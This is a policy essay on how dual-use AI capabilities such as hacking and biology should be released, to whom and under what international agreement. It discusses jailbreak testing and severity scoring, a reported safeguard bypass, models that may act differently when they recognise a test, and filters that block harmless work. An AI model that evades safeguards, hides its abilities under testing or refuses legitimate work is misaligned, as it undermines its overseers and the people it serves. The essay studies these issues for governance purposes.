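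Advance notice might have let an attacker rush to use the model before access ended. The government could have avoided that by exempting allied testing bodies and vetted defenders, or by warning allied governments confidentially. It made a similar exemption for American organisations two weeks later. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

Commerce put no controls on other companies' models. An official told Axios that those models did not reach the level set by Mythos, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration. This rule is consistent if the danger lies in what a model could do once its safeguards fail. On that view, weaker models' ability to repeat Amazon's demonstration doesn't show that the government treated Anthropic unfairly. But officials had not published the level, so other developers could not tell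 whether their models reached it.

The Pentagon dispute made suspicion of bias hard to dispel. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order, according to Fortune (2026), but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Officials' complaints about Anthropic's attitude added to the suspicion. One person familiar with their thinking told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that without a technical fix the outcome might depend on everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

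The best evidence that the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI evenly is that in late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't quite the process his company thought was optimal. OpenAI's customers had even less to appeal against than Anthropic's, because OpenAI had complied with a request and there was no order for a court to review.

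## How can one judge which capabilities to release, and to whom?

In June, Anthropic and the US government argued about Amazon's finding without any agreed way to measure how serious it was. A procedure settled in advance could ask four questions about each dangerous capability of a new model:

1. Could the model, with its safeguards off, help someone cause severe harm? If not, the developer can release the capability freely.
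2. How much would the release add to what attackers can already do? If it would add almost nothing, a restriction protects nobody.
3. Can safeguards keep the dangerous part of the capability from the public? If so, the developer can put the model on general release.
4. If they can't, who could use the capability to reduce the harm, and how long should they have it before everyone else?

Vetting users is slow and shuts people out, so it comes last.

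### Capability thresholds

To judge whether a model could cause severe harm, most developers use capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which stricter release conditions begin to apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares capability thresholds with three alternatives:

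| Threshold | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Calculations used in training | More computing power doesn't always mean more danger |
| Capability | Performance on tests of dangerous skills | The tests may cover the wrong skills |
| Outcome | Whether the model could help bring about a specified disaster | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
| Risk | How likely and how large the harm is | Nobody can estimate these figures reliably |

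The Forum suggests using computing power to pick out the models worth examining, then having testers compare each one with a reference model to see whether its abilities are materially different.

Most companies base their hacking thresholds on whether a model can help a novice carry out a sophisticated attack, and whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help. But the thresholds are loosely worded. Amazon's requires "material" uplift, meaning extra ability, for a moderately skilled attacker, and one of Microsoft's requires "meaningful" uplift for an attacker of low to medium skill. The Forum concedes that developers still have to judge for themselves how much uplift is significant. It also notes that most thresholds barely address expert, well-funded attackers, who may be able to do the most harm.

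Tests can make a model look weaker than it is. A model that succeeds in 26% of its attempts to break into a test network would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures can't rule out a success rate close to that. A much lower rate could be enough for an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes.

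A test that is too easy can overstate a model's abilities. Meta's first cyber threshold is the automated takeover of a company-sized network protected to best-practice standards. Nobody was watching for intruders in AISI's simulated networks, so Mythos Preview's success there doesn't show that it would meet Meta's threshold. Results also go out of date quickly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. Testers who examine an early version may therefore learn little about the version that goes on sale.

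Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic (2026) put three new versions of its safety policy into force between 29 April and 8 July, and its August risk report records an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company should be able to correct its policy when it learns something new, but outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a change made to keep to a launch schedule. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk. Numbers would make it easier to see when a company had relaxed its policy, but they could also give false confidence about dangers that nobody can yet measure well.

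### Public and classified thresholds

Under the June executive order, the NSA decides whether a model passes a classified threshold. Secrecy makes the tests harder to game, but developers have to guess what the threshold is, and outsiders can't check the result.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, doubt that an arbitrary process with unknown standards would reliably make anyone safer. They suspect that approval may depend on good relations with the government at least as much as on safety. They also worry that a company that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell officials if it expected an improvised crackdown.

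Hiding the test questions provides most of the benefit of secrecy, so a government could classify them and still publish the level of ability that triggers restrictions. Similarly, the testing company Gray Swan publishes its methods and each model's results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, proposes that civilian, defence, intelligence and health agencies together set hazard levels for AI, decide which safeguards each level requires, and publish the scale within six months. It bases the scale on the biosafety levels for laboratories and the hazard categories for nuclear facilities.

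If a threshold is public, developers might stop just short of it, so officials would need to set it some way below the point of real danger. In biology, parts of the threshold may have to stay vague, because a precise list of the steps where weapon-makers most need help would be useful to them.

### Marginal risk

A model can pass a threshold and still add little marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. In an invented example, suppose criminals carry out 100 serious attacks a year with existing tools. If a new model went on sale, they would attempt 130, but defenders using the same model would stop 20. The release would then add 10 attacks a year, though it might add nearly 30 at first because defenders need time to repair their systems.

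OpenAI did this kind of assessment for gpt-oss, whose weights it released in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might after downloading it. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises, then compared both with other open and closed models. Even the fine-tuned versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" level for biological risk.

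The result depends heavily on which models are compared. Customers could use o3 only through hosted services, where a provider could monitor them and cut off their access. A somewhat weaker model that anyone can download might still give an attacker something new, so the comparison with other open models is more informative. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

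Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. If a rule allowed any release that added no more than 10% to the existing risk, ten releases could raise the risk to 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times, its original level without breaking the rule. One careless release would also make every later one look harmless. Measuring each model against the tools available on a fixed date, as well as against today's, would show how far the risk had risen in total.

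### Testing the safeguards

A hosted model may have a dangerous ability that its users can't reach. Safeguard tests measure how often, or how easily, an attacker can reach it anyway. Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a safeguard. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance in November was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Even at those low rates, attackers can succeed by trying repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% success rate would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.986^100). Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that notices repeated attempts can close the account. The risk therefore depends heavily on monitoring, which a test of single attempts doesn't measure. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety non-profit FAR.AI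 instead estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on tests like these. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduced an index that also counts whether models answer harmless questions. Even a good result shows only that particular testers didn't get past the model's safeguards in the time they had.

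### How serious is a jailbreak?

Developers expect some jailbreaks to succeed, so they need to know which ones are urgent, and governments need to know when to step in. In July Anthropic published a draft of the scale it was developing for cyber jailbreaks. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Reviewers score four criteria:

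- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is how many kinds of target or attack the same jailbreak works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick remedy, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

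In one hypothetical case, a jailbreak gets a model to point out one old flaw that every scanner already detects. In another, a jailbreak gets a model to write working exploits against many kinds of well-protected software, much faster than an expert could.

| Criterion | Minor case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because free tools do the same | 4, because it greatly speeds up experts |
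| Breadth | Not scored; it works on one flaw | Highest score; it works on many kinds of target |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored, though it works at the first try | Highest score; it works at the first try |
| Discoverability | Not scored, though the technique is online | Highest score; the technique is online |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The minor jailbreak gets the lowest rating because it gives people nothing new, even though anyone can find and use it. If a trusted tester had found the severe one and kept it secret, its discoverability score would be 0 and its total lower, but the total would jump as soon as the technique leaked. A government deciding how fast to act should therefore look at capability gain and breadth separately, as well as the total.

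Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used open-source library. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but one with the same effect today would be rated CJS-0.

Amazon's finding would probably also rate at or near CJS-0 if reviewers scored only the demonstration in the report. Before scoring the capability gain as zero, they would need to try the bypass on harder tasks, as Mowshowitz suggested.

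It also matters who does the scoring, because the company whose safeguard failed has an interest in a low score. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. Its leader, Adam Gleave, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that developers listen to its reports but dispute how severe the findings are, and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Less well-connected researchers may not report jailbreaks at all, since looking for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. Ferreira reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry rating system modelled on the standard severity scale for software flaws. A shared scale should make disputes easier to follow, but the scores would be more credible if someone other than the developers assigned them.

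### Why filters block harmless requests

For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. It prohibits help with ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems and similar attacks. It also blocks high-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits and testing a client's defences by trying to break in, until it can better check who is asking. Low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning public systems, often gets through, but the filters stop a large share of it. Benign work, such as debugging and installing patches, should get through, though the filters sometimes stop that too.

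Anthropic deliberately blocks a lot of low-risk work. A filter can't separate harmful from harmless requests exactly, so catching more of the harmful ones means blocking more of the harmless ones. Anthropic calls the harmless requests it knowingly blocks a safety margin, and says Amazon's bypass got only requests within this margin past the filter.

Suppose that users send 1 million cyber requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A loose filter stops 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, so it lets 50 harmful requests through and blocks about 20,000 harmless ones. A strict filter stops 99% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, so it lets 10 harmful requests through and blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. For each additional harmful request it stops, the strict filter blocks about 2,000 more harmless ones.

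That may be justified if one of those 40 requests could shut down a power grid. But much of the burden falls on defenders, because their work looks most like an attacker's. Anthropic also tries to stop users without vetted access, including some small security firms, from using Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can't find. Those are the flaws for which a defender would most want a better model.

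### Giving defenders a capability first

Vetted access can give defenders the capabilities that the filters block. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers of access. Anyone could use simple models made for learning. Stronger models for research would require more registration, identity checks and monitoring as their abilities grew. Frontier models would go only to vetted organisations. Assessors would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, how serious a mistake would be in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would decide the tier, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into a lower tier by calling it educational. Independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would define the tiers.

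Taken literally, this scheme would have kept Fable 5 from all ordinary customers, although most had no use for its hacking or biology skills. Anthropic's practice of restricting particular capabilities shuts out fewer people. The proposal's conditions for frontier access would still suit a programme for defenders. Identity checks tie each account to someone the developer can hold responsible, and logging and revocation work as they do for any hosted model.

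Each condition has a drawback. Defenders' logs may contain secret code and descriptions of unfixed flaws, so a stolen log could be as dangerous as a stolen model. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026) that in September Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining their data. This protects customers better but may leave investigators with less evidence after an attack.

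Revocable access also makes defenders dependent on whoever can revoke it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the countries where the developers are based can withdraw it within days. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access. A useful guarantee would specify the grounds for cutting a defender off and the notice required, with an exception for clear misuse.

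A head start also needs an end date. Without one, the first recipients keep their advantage and the developer keeps profitable captive customers. The head start has to be long enough for defenders to find flaws, repair them and install the repairs. Maintainers fixed some of Project Glasswing's serious findings within weeks, but most of the reported flaws were still unfixed months later. Waiting for every fix could therefore take years, and by then competitors would probably have released similar models.

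A fixed period of perhaps 90 days would therefore work better than an open-ended one. An outside body could extend it once if a critical system still lacked a fix. After that, the developer would have to offer the capability more widely, with safeguards that had passed outside tests, or explain publicly why it was still too dangerous.

### Who should get early access?

Some fairly uncontroversial criteria for choosing defenders are how many people depend on an organisation's systems, whether it can fix the flaws it finds, and whether it can keep its account secure. These criteria often conflict. A rural hospital may badly need protection but have nobody who can repair code or guard access to a dangerous model. It might gain more if its equipment suppliers, or a security team it shares with other hospitals, got the model on its behalf.

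The choice becomes political once governments and operators of national infrastructure apply for access. Suppose a company decides to give a model early to those who would make democracies more resilient, because an attacker with such a model could help bring down an elected government. The company would first have to decide which countries are democratic enough. Political scientists disagree about how to measure democracy, especially while events are unfolding. After a disputed election, two rival governments might both ask for the model to protect the state's computers, and the company would influence the outcome by helping either one. An ally might become less democratic after getting access, or a powerful autocracy might press a smaller country to share the model. Voters cannot remove a company that handles such questions badly, as they can a government.

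A company that tries to stay out of politics by giving the model only to organisations with a good record in cyber defence must still decide whose record counts. An American company may think first of the firms that protect its American customers, while people in a smaller country may trust their own national cybersecurity agency more.

This argument is strong for government agencies but much weaker for shared software. A company can help repair a code library without judging the democracies and dictatorships that use it. It can also rule out a few recipients, which takes less political judgement than ranking all the others. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid contributing to human rights abuses, so a developer has grounds to refuse an agency that would probably use the model against dissidents.

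Letting one government choose would not be enough either, as the first, all-American list of trusted partners for Mythos 5 showed. Applicants would be better protected if a body that answers to several countries set and published the criteria. They would also need written reasons for a refusal and somewhere to appeal.

### Does the procedure work for biology?

By May 2025, the industry was moving towards a consensus on a core biosafety threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). But it is harder to test whether a model has crossed a threshold in biology than in cybersecurity. Testers can run a software exploit in a sealed container to see whether it works, but they cannot responsibly build a dangerous pathogen to check a model's instructions, so they have to rely on substitutes such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks.

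The marginal risk also looks higher in biology. Weaker models could repeat what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, but according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help with biology that they couldn't find anywhere else. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but the claim is more believable because it runs against the company's commercial interest.

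Biology requests are particularly hard to filter because good and harmful research can involve the same steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In August Anthropic retrained Fable 5's broad biology filter on more detailed rules, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't. Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, so the safeguards also slow medical research.

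A head start is worth less in biology than in software. When a defender finds a software flaw and the maker fixes it, attackers can no longer use that flaw on any updated machine. Discovering how to make a virus more dangerous doesn't protect anyone, and there is no equivalent of a software update for the human body. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think software defenders may have needed only a few weeks with Mythos, whereas developing vaccines, stockpiling equipment and building resilient infrastructure take far longer. A vaccine company that got a model 90 days early might come up with a promising design in that time, but it would still have to test the vaccine on people and manufacture it.

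The contrast has exceptions. Many hospitals and factories run old equipment that nobody can update, and fixes for open-source software can take months. But some biological defences can improve quickly. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and could update their screening software before a new model went on general release.

Early access should follow different rules in biology than in software. In software, the best recipients are those whose repairs protect many other people. Most biologists want the model for their own research, so reviewers should check whether the project is legitimate and the laboratory is secure. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life science professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards.

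A 90-day limit would make little sense here, because the danger may be just as great after it expires. It would be better to relax the restrictions only when particular defences are in place, such as reliable screening by all major DNA suppliers. Some of those defences take years to build, so governments would have to start before a model made them urgent.

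## What would an international framework contain?

No international agreement determines who may use a dual-use AI capability or when they may start. Several people have proposed one since April 2026, mostly in outline. The proposals differ in who would join, what would trigger an obligation, what members would share, who could delay a release and what would happen after a breach. Many would regulate the pace of AI development and contain little about release.

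### Release and pace

Rules on release, which govern who may use an existing model, are easier to check than rules on pace, which govern how fast anyone may build a stronger one. Outsiders notice when a company offers a model to the public or publishes its weights, but a training run happens inside a data centre and can stay secret.

The most widely supported appeal of the summer came in late July, when 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the full text. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now. They mentioned releases only in passing, as something others were already working to monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but it sets no trigger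 or deadline and gives no one the power to stop anything. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, signed it and added that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

The most restrictive proposal is a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

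The coalition would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year. After three years, a training run at the limit could achieve what once took 27 times as much computing power. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then other measures to disrupt their projects. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean forgoing useful technology, giving up the US lead and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these drawbacks, but concede that the political will does not exist.

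The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposes a milder, conditional treaty that would pause AI if government safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable. It summarises the plan in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, and the full argument is in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

Even the strictest halt would not have settled the disputes over Mythos. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, and they say that controlling the use of one that already exists would take more invasive measures. Their plan has no rule for deciding whether a hospital, for example, should get access to Mythos. Countries could therefore adopt a halt and still need an agreement on release. They could also reach that agreement without accepting the case for a halt.

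### The proposals compared

Bengio's regulator, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, would decide whether AI capabilities are released, a power that most of the other proposals lack. He told Nolan that "there needs to be an agency really in charge" of decisions like Anthropic's, but he did not describe its membership, procedure or penalties.

Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed three parallel tracks in *Transformative AI has arrived. It demands urgent global action* (The Boston Globe, 2026). The US and Chinese governments would agree on red lines for where the technology must never be used. Academic and industry experts from both countries would meet informally to work out technical recommendations and build trust. A US panel would have about three months to advise Congress. All three groups would meet again at least once a year,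 and the government talks could later expand to the G20 or the United Nations. Reif's plan would start a negotiation, but it leaves open how the red lines would apply to releases.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts the private reporting of software flaws to AI capabilities. It divides the work among three groups. Finders, such as developers and outside testers, report evidence of a dangerous capability. A coordinator, ideally inside the US government, sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders. Defenders, such as government agencies and companies that make DNA to order, act on them before the capability becomes public. This is the most detailed of the proposals on notification, but it covers only the United States.

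The newest proposal is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers from Beijing and the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors included Alibaba, Huawei and the British Standards Institution. The proposal, which does not cover military uses, recommends joint testing, shared records of whether companies keep their safety promises, common forms for reporting incidents, and phased release of open-weight models.

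| Proposal | Who joins | What triggers a duty | What members share | Who can delay a release | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's agency | Many countries, including China | Developing or deploying an advanced system | Unspecified | The agency | Unspecified |
| Reif's three tracks | The US and China, later the G20 or UN | Crossing an agreed red line | Technical advice | Nobody named | Unspecified |
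| Coordinated disclosure | US agencies and companies | Evidence of a dual-use capability | Reports on the capability | The developer | Left to US law |
| Joint testing and reporting | Any country | Tests, major updates and incidents | Test results, safety records and incident reports | No international body | Corrections and a retest |
| Halt to superintelligence | A coalition led by the US and China | Training above 10^22 calculations | The location and use of AI chips | The coalition, by blocking training | Sanctions, then stronger measures |

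The proposals with the most detailed procedures for sharing information give nobody new power over a release. Some commentators consider this realistic. An article in UN Today calls verification "close to impossible" and a comprehensive treaty unrealistic. It suggests that major powers instead agree on thresholds, testing standards and incident reports.

### Why would a country keep its promise?

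The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. The sequel, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), proposes limits that countries can verify and report on and independent auditors can check. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would still need enough confidence that the other was also constrained.

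A simple invented game shows how much confidence that might take in release decisions. Two countries each decide whether to hold back dangerous models. If both hold back, each gains 4. If both release, each gains 2. If only one releases, it gains 3 and the other gets nothing. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average, and releasing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only if p is above two thirds. A government that is 50% sure its rival will hold back therefore does better by releasing. If audits raise its confidence to 80%, it does better by holding back.

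The result depends on the payoffs. If releasing alone is worth 5, it beats holding back no matter how sure a government is that the other will hold back, so audits can't help. A penalty of 2 for releasing alone would restore the first case. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) proposes a penalty of this kind for a deal on the pace of AI development, with the United States threatening to throttle trade. Salib adds that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

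Critics of arms control think countries have much to gain from acting alone. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the prospect that AI will greatly amplify a state's power. This is a serious objection to limits on development but a weaker one to limits on release, because a government can use a model itself while the company waits to sell it. Countries would therefore give up less under an agreement on release, though the agreement would not restrict their own use of the model.

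Taken together, the proposals and the disputes of 2026 suggest seven elements for an agreement on release.

### Common definitions

Two countries can test the same model and reach different conclusions because they classify risks differently or set different tasks. Companies can exploit these differences. When governments objected to sexualised deepfakes made with the Grok model, its developer xAI blocked them only where they were illegal, according to Just Security. A developer could similarly launch a model with hacking abilities first in the country that defined that risk most loosely.

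Definitions would help developers too. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball predicted that without a safety standard, US officials would refuse every request for a general release. Officials were more flexible than that, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both went on general release in July, but neither developer had a published standard to meet.

A useful definition would separate what a model can do from the risk that remains once its safeguards are on, as the World Internet Conference recommends. What the model can do without safeguards could trigger the duty to notify other countries, and the remaining risk could determine whether it was ready for public release. In June, Anthropic and the US government argued partly about which of these mattered.

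Precise wording takes time to negotiate, and countries may agree only on a threshold so high that it rarely applies. If the wording is vague, O'Brien and colleagues warn, companies afraid of liability would report everything, while others would stay silent for fear that legal protections wouldn't cover their reports. A short list of agreed abilities, starting with hacking, would be a sensible first step. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to start with something similar in their September talks, a way to define urgent safety concerns.

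### Early notification

Anthropic chose whom to brief about Mythos Preview, and some European regulators learned little. A duty to notify would give every member the same minimum warning. The developer would tell its own government as soon as a model crossed the threshold, even during training, and that government would tell the other members within days.

An invented example in the proposal by O'Brien and colleagues illustrates what happens without the second step. A US company discovers during training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, and US agencies use the model to find and repair flaws. A year later, a rival country builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves almost nothing. Repairs to widely used software would also protect people abroad, but nobody in the example looks for flaws in a foreign power grid or warns its operator.

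Few governments are ready for this. The World Internet Conference examined public evidence from 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. Around a quarter had such arrangements for reporting incidents.

The main drawback is that a warning can leak. Thieves would then learn which company to target, and competitors would learn that the ability is within reach. Members could limit the damage by sharing only the level of ability, the planned release date and a contact person. Unrepaired flaws should be reported only to the software's maker, since some of the governments receiving the notice also collect flaws for spying.

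### Mutual recognition of tests

A developer that sells worldwide could face a separate test in every member country, and most countries lack the staff to run one. If members accepted one another's results, developers would go through fewer tests and small countries would get evidence they could not produce themselves.

An international framework would have to begin modestly. Experts told O'Brien and colleagues that testers often can't reuse an evaluation of one company's model on another's. The World Internet Conference suggests starting with shared methods and joint tests, then gradually exploring mutual recognition. Each test record would list the tester, what they examined, the remaining risks and when another review is due.

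To stop developers from choosing a lenient tester, an agreement could assign testers at random and let any member demand a second test. Members could also accept a test's findings without accepting the testing country's decision about release. For example, a country whose hospitals run old equipment might agree that a model had a certain ability but want a longer wait before release.

### A waiting period

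A fixed wait would guarantee defenders a head start, which the US executive order does not. It would also help cautious companies, because rivals covered by the agreement would have to wait too. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter noted that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems. A wait governments required would be legally safer than one companies arranged among themselves.

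A framework would need a rule for what happens when the testers are late, and that rule is hard to design. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that under OpenAI's proposal for a US law, a developer could release its model if the government's tester missed the deadline. A tester too underfunded to meet its deadlines would then be unable to stop any release. If developers instead had to wait for the tester to finish, the same tester could block a model indefinitely by doing no work. A reasonable compromise would be to allow a single extension, with written reasons, after which the developer could release the model unless an authority formally decided to stop it.

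Waiting also shortens a developer's lead. If the nearest competitor is four months behind, a 90-day wait takes up about three quarters of that lead, and a competitor outside the agreement would gain the full 90 days. The wait should therefore apply only to the dangerous capability, so the developer can sell the rest of the model immediately, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### Fair access for defenders abroad

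An agreement could reserve access for defenders in every member country and protect them from losing it because of their nationality. Foreign banks had to ask for access to Mythos Preview in April. In June the US government cut off access for "any foreign national", in the words of the order Froman quotes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

Each additional organisation with access to the model raises the chance of a leak. Suppose that each has a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider use the model during the waiting period, independently of the others. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. With 2,000, it is about 86%. If thirty national security teams used the model on behalf of their local hospitals and utilities instead, it would be about 3%.

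Those teams would need staff who could handle thousands of findings. Some teams would have close ties to intelligence agencies, so members could require them all to report every flaw to the software's maker within a few days. The developer hosts the model and can log its use, so an outside auditor could compare the flaws found with those reported. The audit would not detect a government that copied a flaw before reporting it, although the repair would eventually make the copy useless.

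### Emergency withdrawal, with reasons and appeal

The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* reports that Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass independent tests before they fly. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States needs an option between inaction and a complete shutdown.

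For a hosted model, an authority could first have the developer turn off one capability for the general public. If that failed, it could suspend the model for everyone except vetted defenders and government testers. It could suspend their access too only if the threat came from them or from a stolen account. The authority could act at once, but would have to give the other members its technical reasons within three days and publish a summary. An independent panel would review the order within ten days, whether or not the developer requested it.

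This procedure would slow officials down a little and could expose sensitive evidence. Governments would also resist letting a foreign panel overrule a national security order. They might accept a weaker version in which the panel could only publish its opinion on whether the evidence supported the order.

### Review dates

Any threshold will go out of date quickly. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews. A capability level that was dangerous when members signed could be ordinary a year later, and the agreement would then delay models that added no risk. Reif suggests meeting at least yearly, but every six months would be safer for cyber thresholds.

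Individual restrictions need expiry dates too. Each should lapse unless someone renews it and gives reasons, so that it can't become permanent through neglect or because officials would rather not decide. However, frequent reviews give companies and governments more chances to lobby for looser rules. Members could limit this by letting a technical group adjust the tests and keeping political decisions for the yearly meeting.

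### From notification to general release

Suppose six countries have joined an agreement with all seven elements. A developer in one of them, country A, is training a new model. Under the agreement, a model reaches the cyber threshold if, with its safeguards off, it breaks into a defended test network in at least 10% of attempts.

| Day | What happens | How it could fail |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts, and the developer tells country A's testing body | The developer tests too little, or stays silent |
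| 3 | Country A notifies the other five members | The notice leaks, or country A delays it |
| 30 | Testers from A and B report 34 successes in 200 attempts, and the 90-day wait begins | The testers lack staff or computing power |
| 31 | National teams and 150 software makers get access | A user leaks access, or a government keeps flaws for itself |
| 120 | Makers have fixed 1,400 of 2,000 serious flaws, and the members extend the wait once, by 30 days, for a payment network | The remaining fixes take years |
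| 150 | The developer begins general release, with filters that both testing bodies have tried to break | The testers miss a jailbreak |
| 158 | A researcher reports a serious jailbreak, and country A has the developer turn off the cyber functions for the public | Country A shuts down the whole model under its own security law |
| 168 | The review panel supports the order, and the functions return with a new filter | The panel can't see the evidence |

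The first step can fail even when the developer is honest. If the model's true success rate were 15%, it would still have about an 18% chance of succeeding fewer than twice in 20 attempts. The developer would then conclude that the model was below the threshold and notify nobody. With 200 attempts, the chance of this error falls to about 2%. An agreement should therefore specify the number of attempts as well as the threshold. Catching a dishonest developer would instead take whistleblowers or inspectors inside the company.

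If a company in a seventh country, outside the agreement, published the weights of a similar model on day 75, the remaining 45 days of the wait would do much less good, because attackers could already download most of what the members were holding back. Defenders would need the better model at once. The agreement should let members end the wait early in that case and release the model with safeguards. To make that decision, somebody must be able to compare the two models within days.

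The developer might also break the rules and launch on day 60. Country A could fine it, and the other members could bar the model from their markets until the tests were complete. These measures would work reasonably well for a hosted product whose maker wanted customers in all six countries. If the developer had published the weights, the members could only punish it afterwards.

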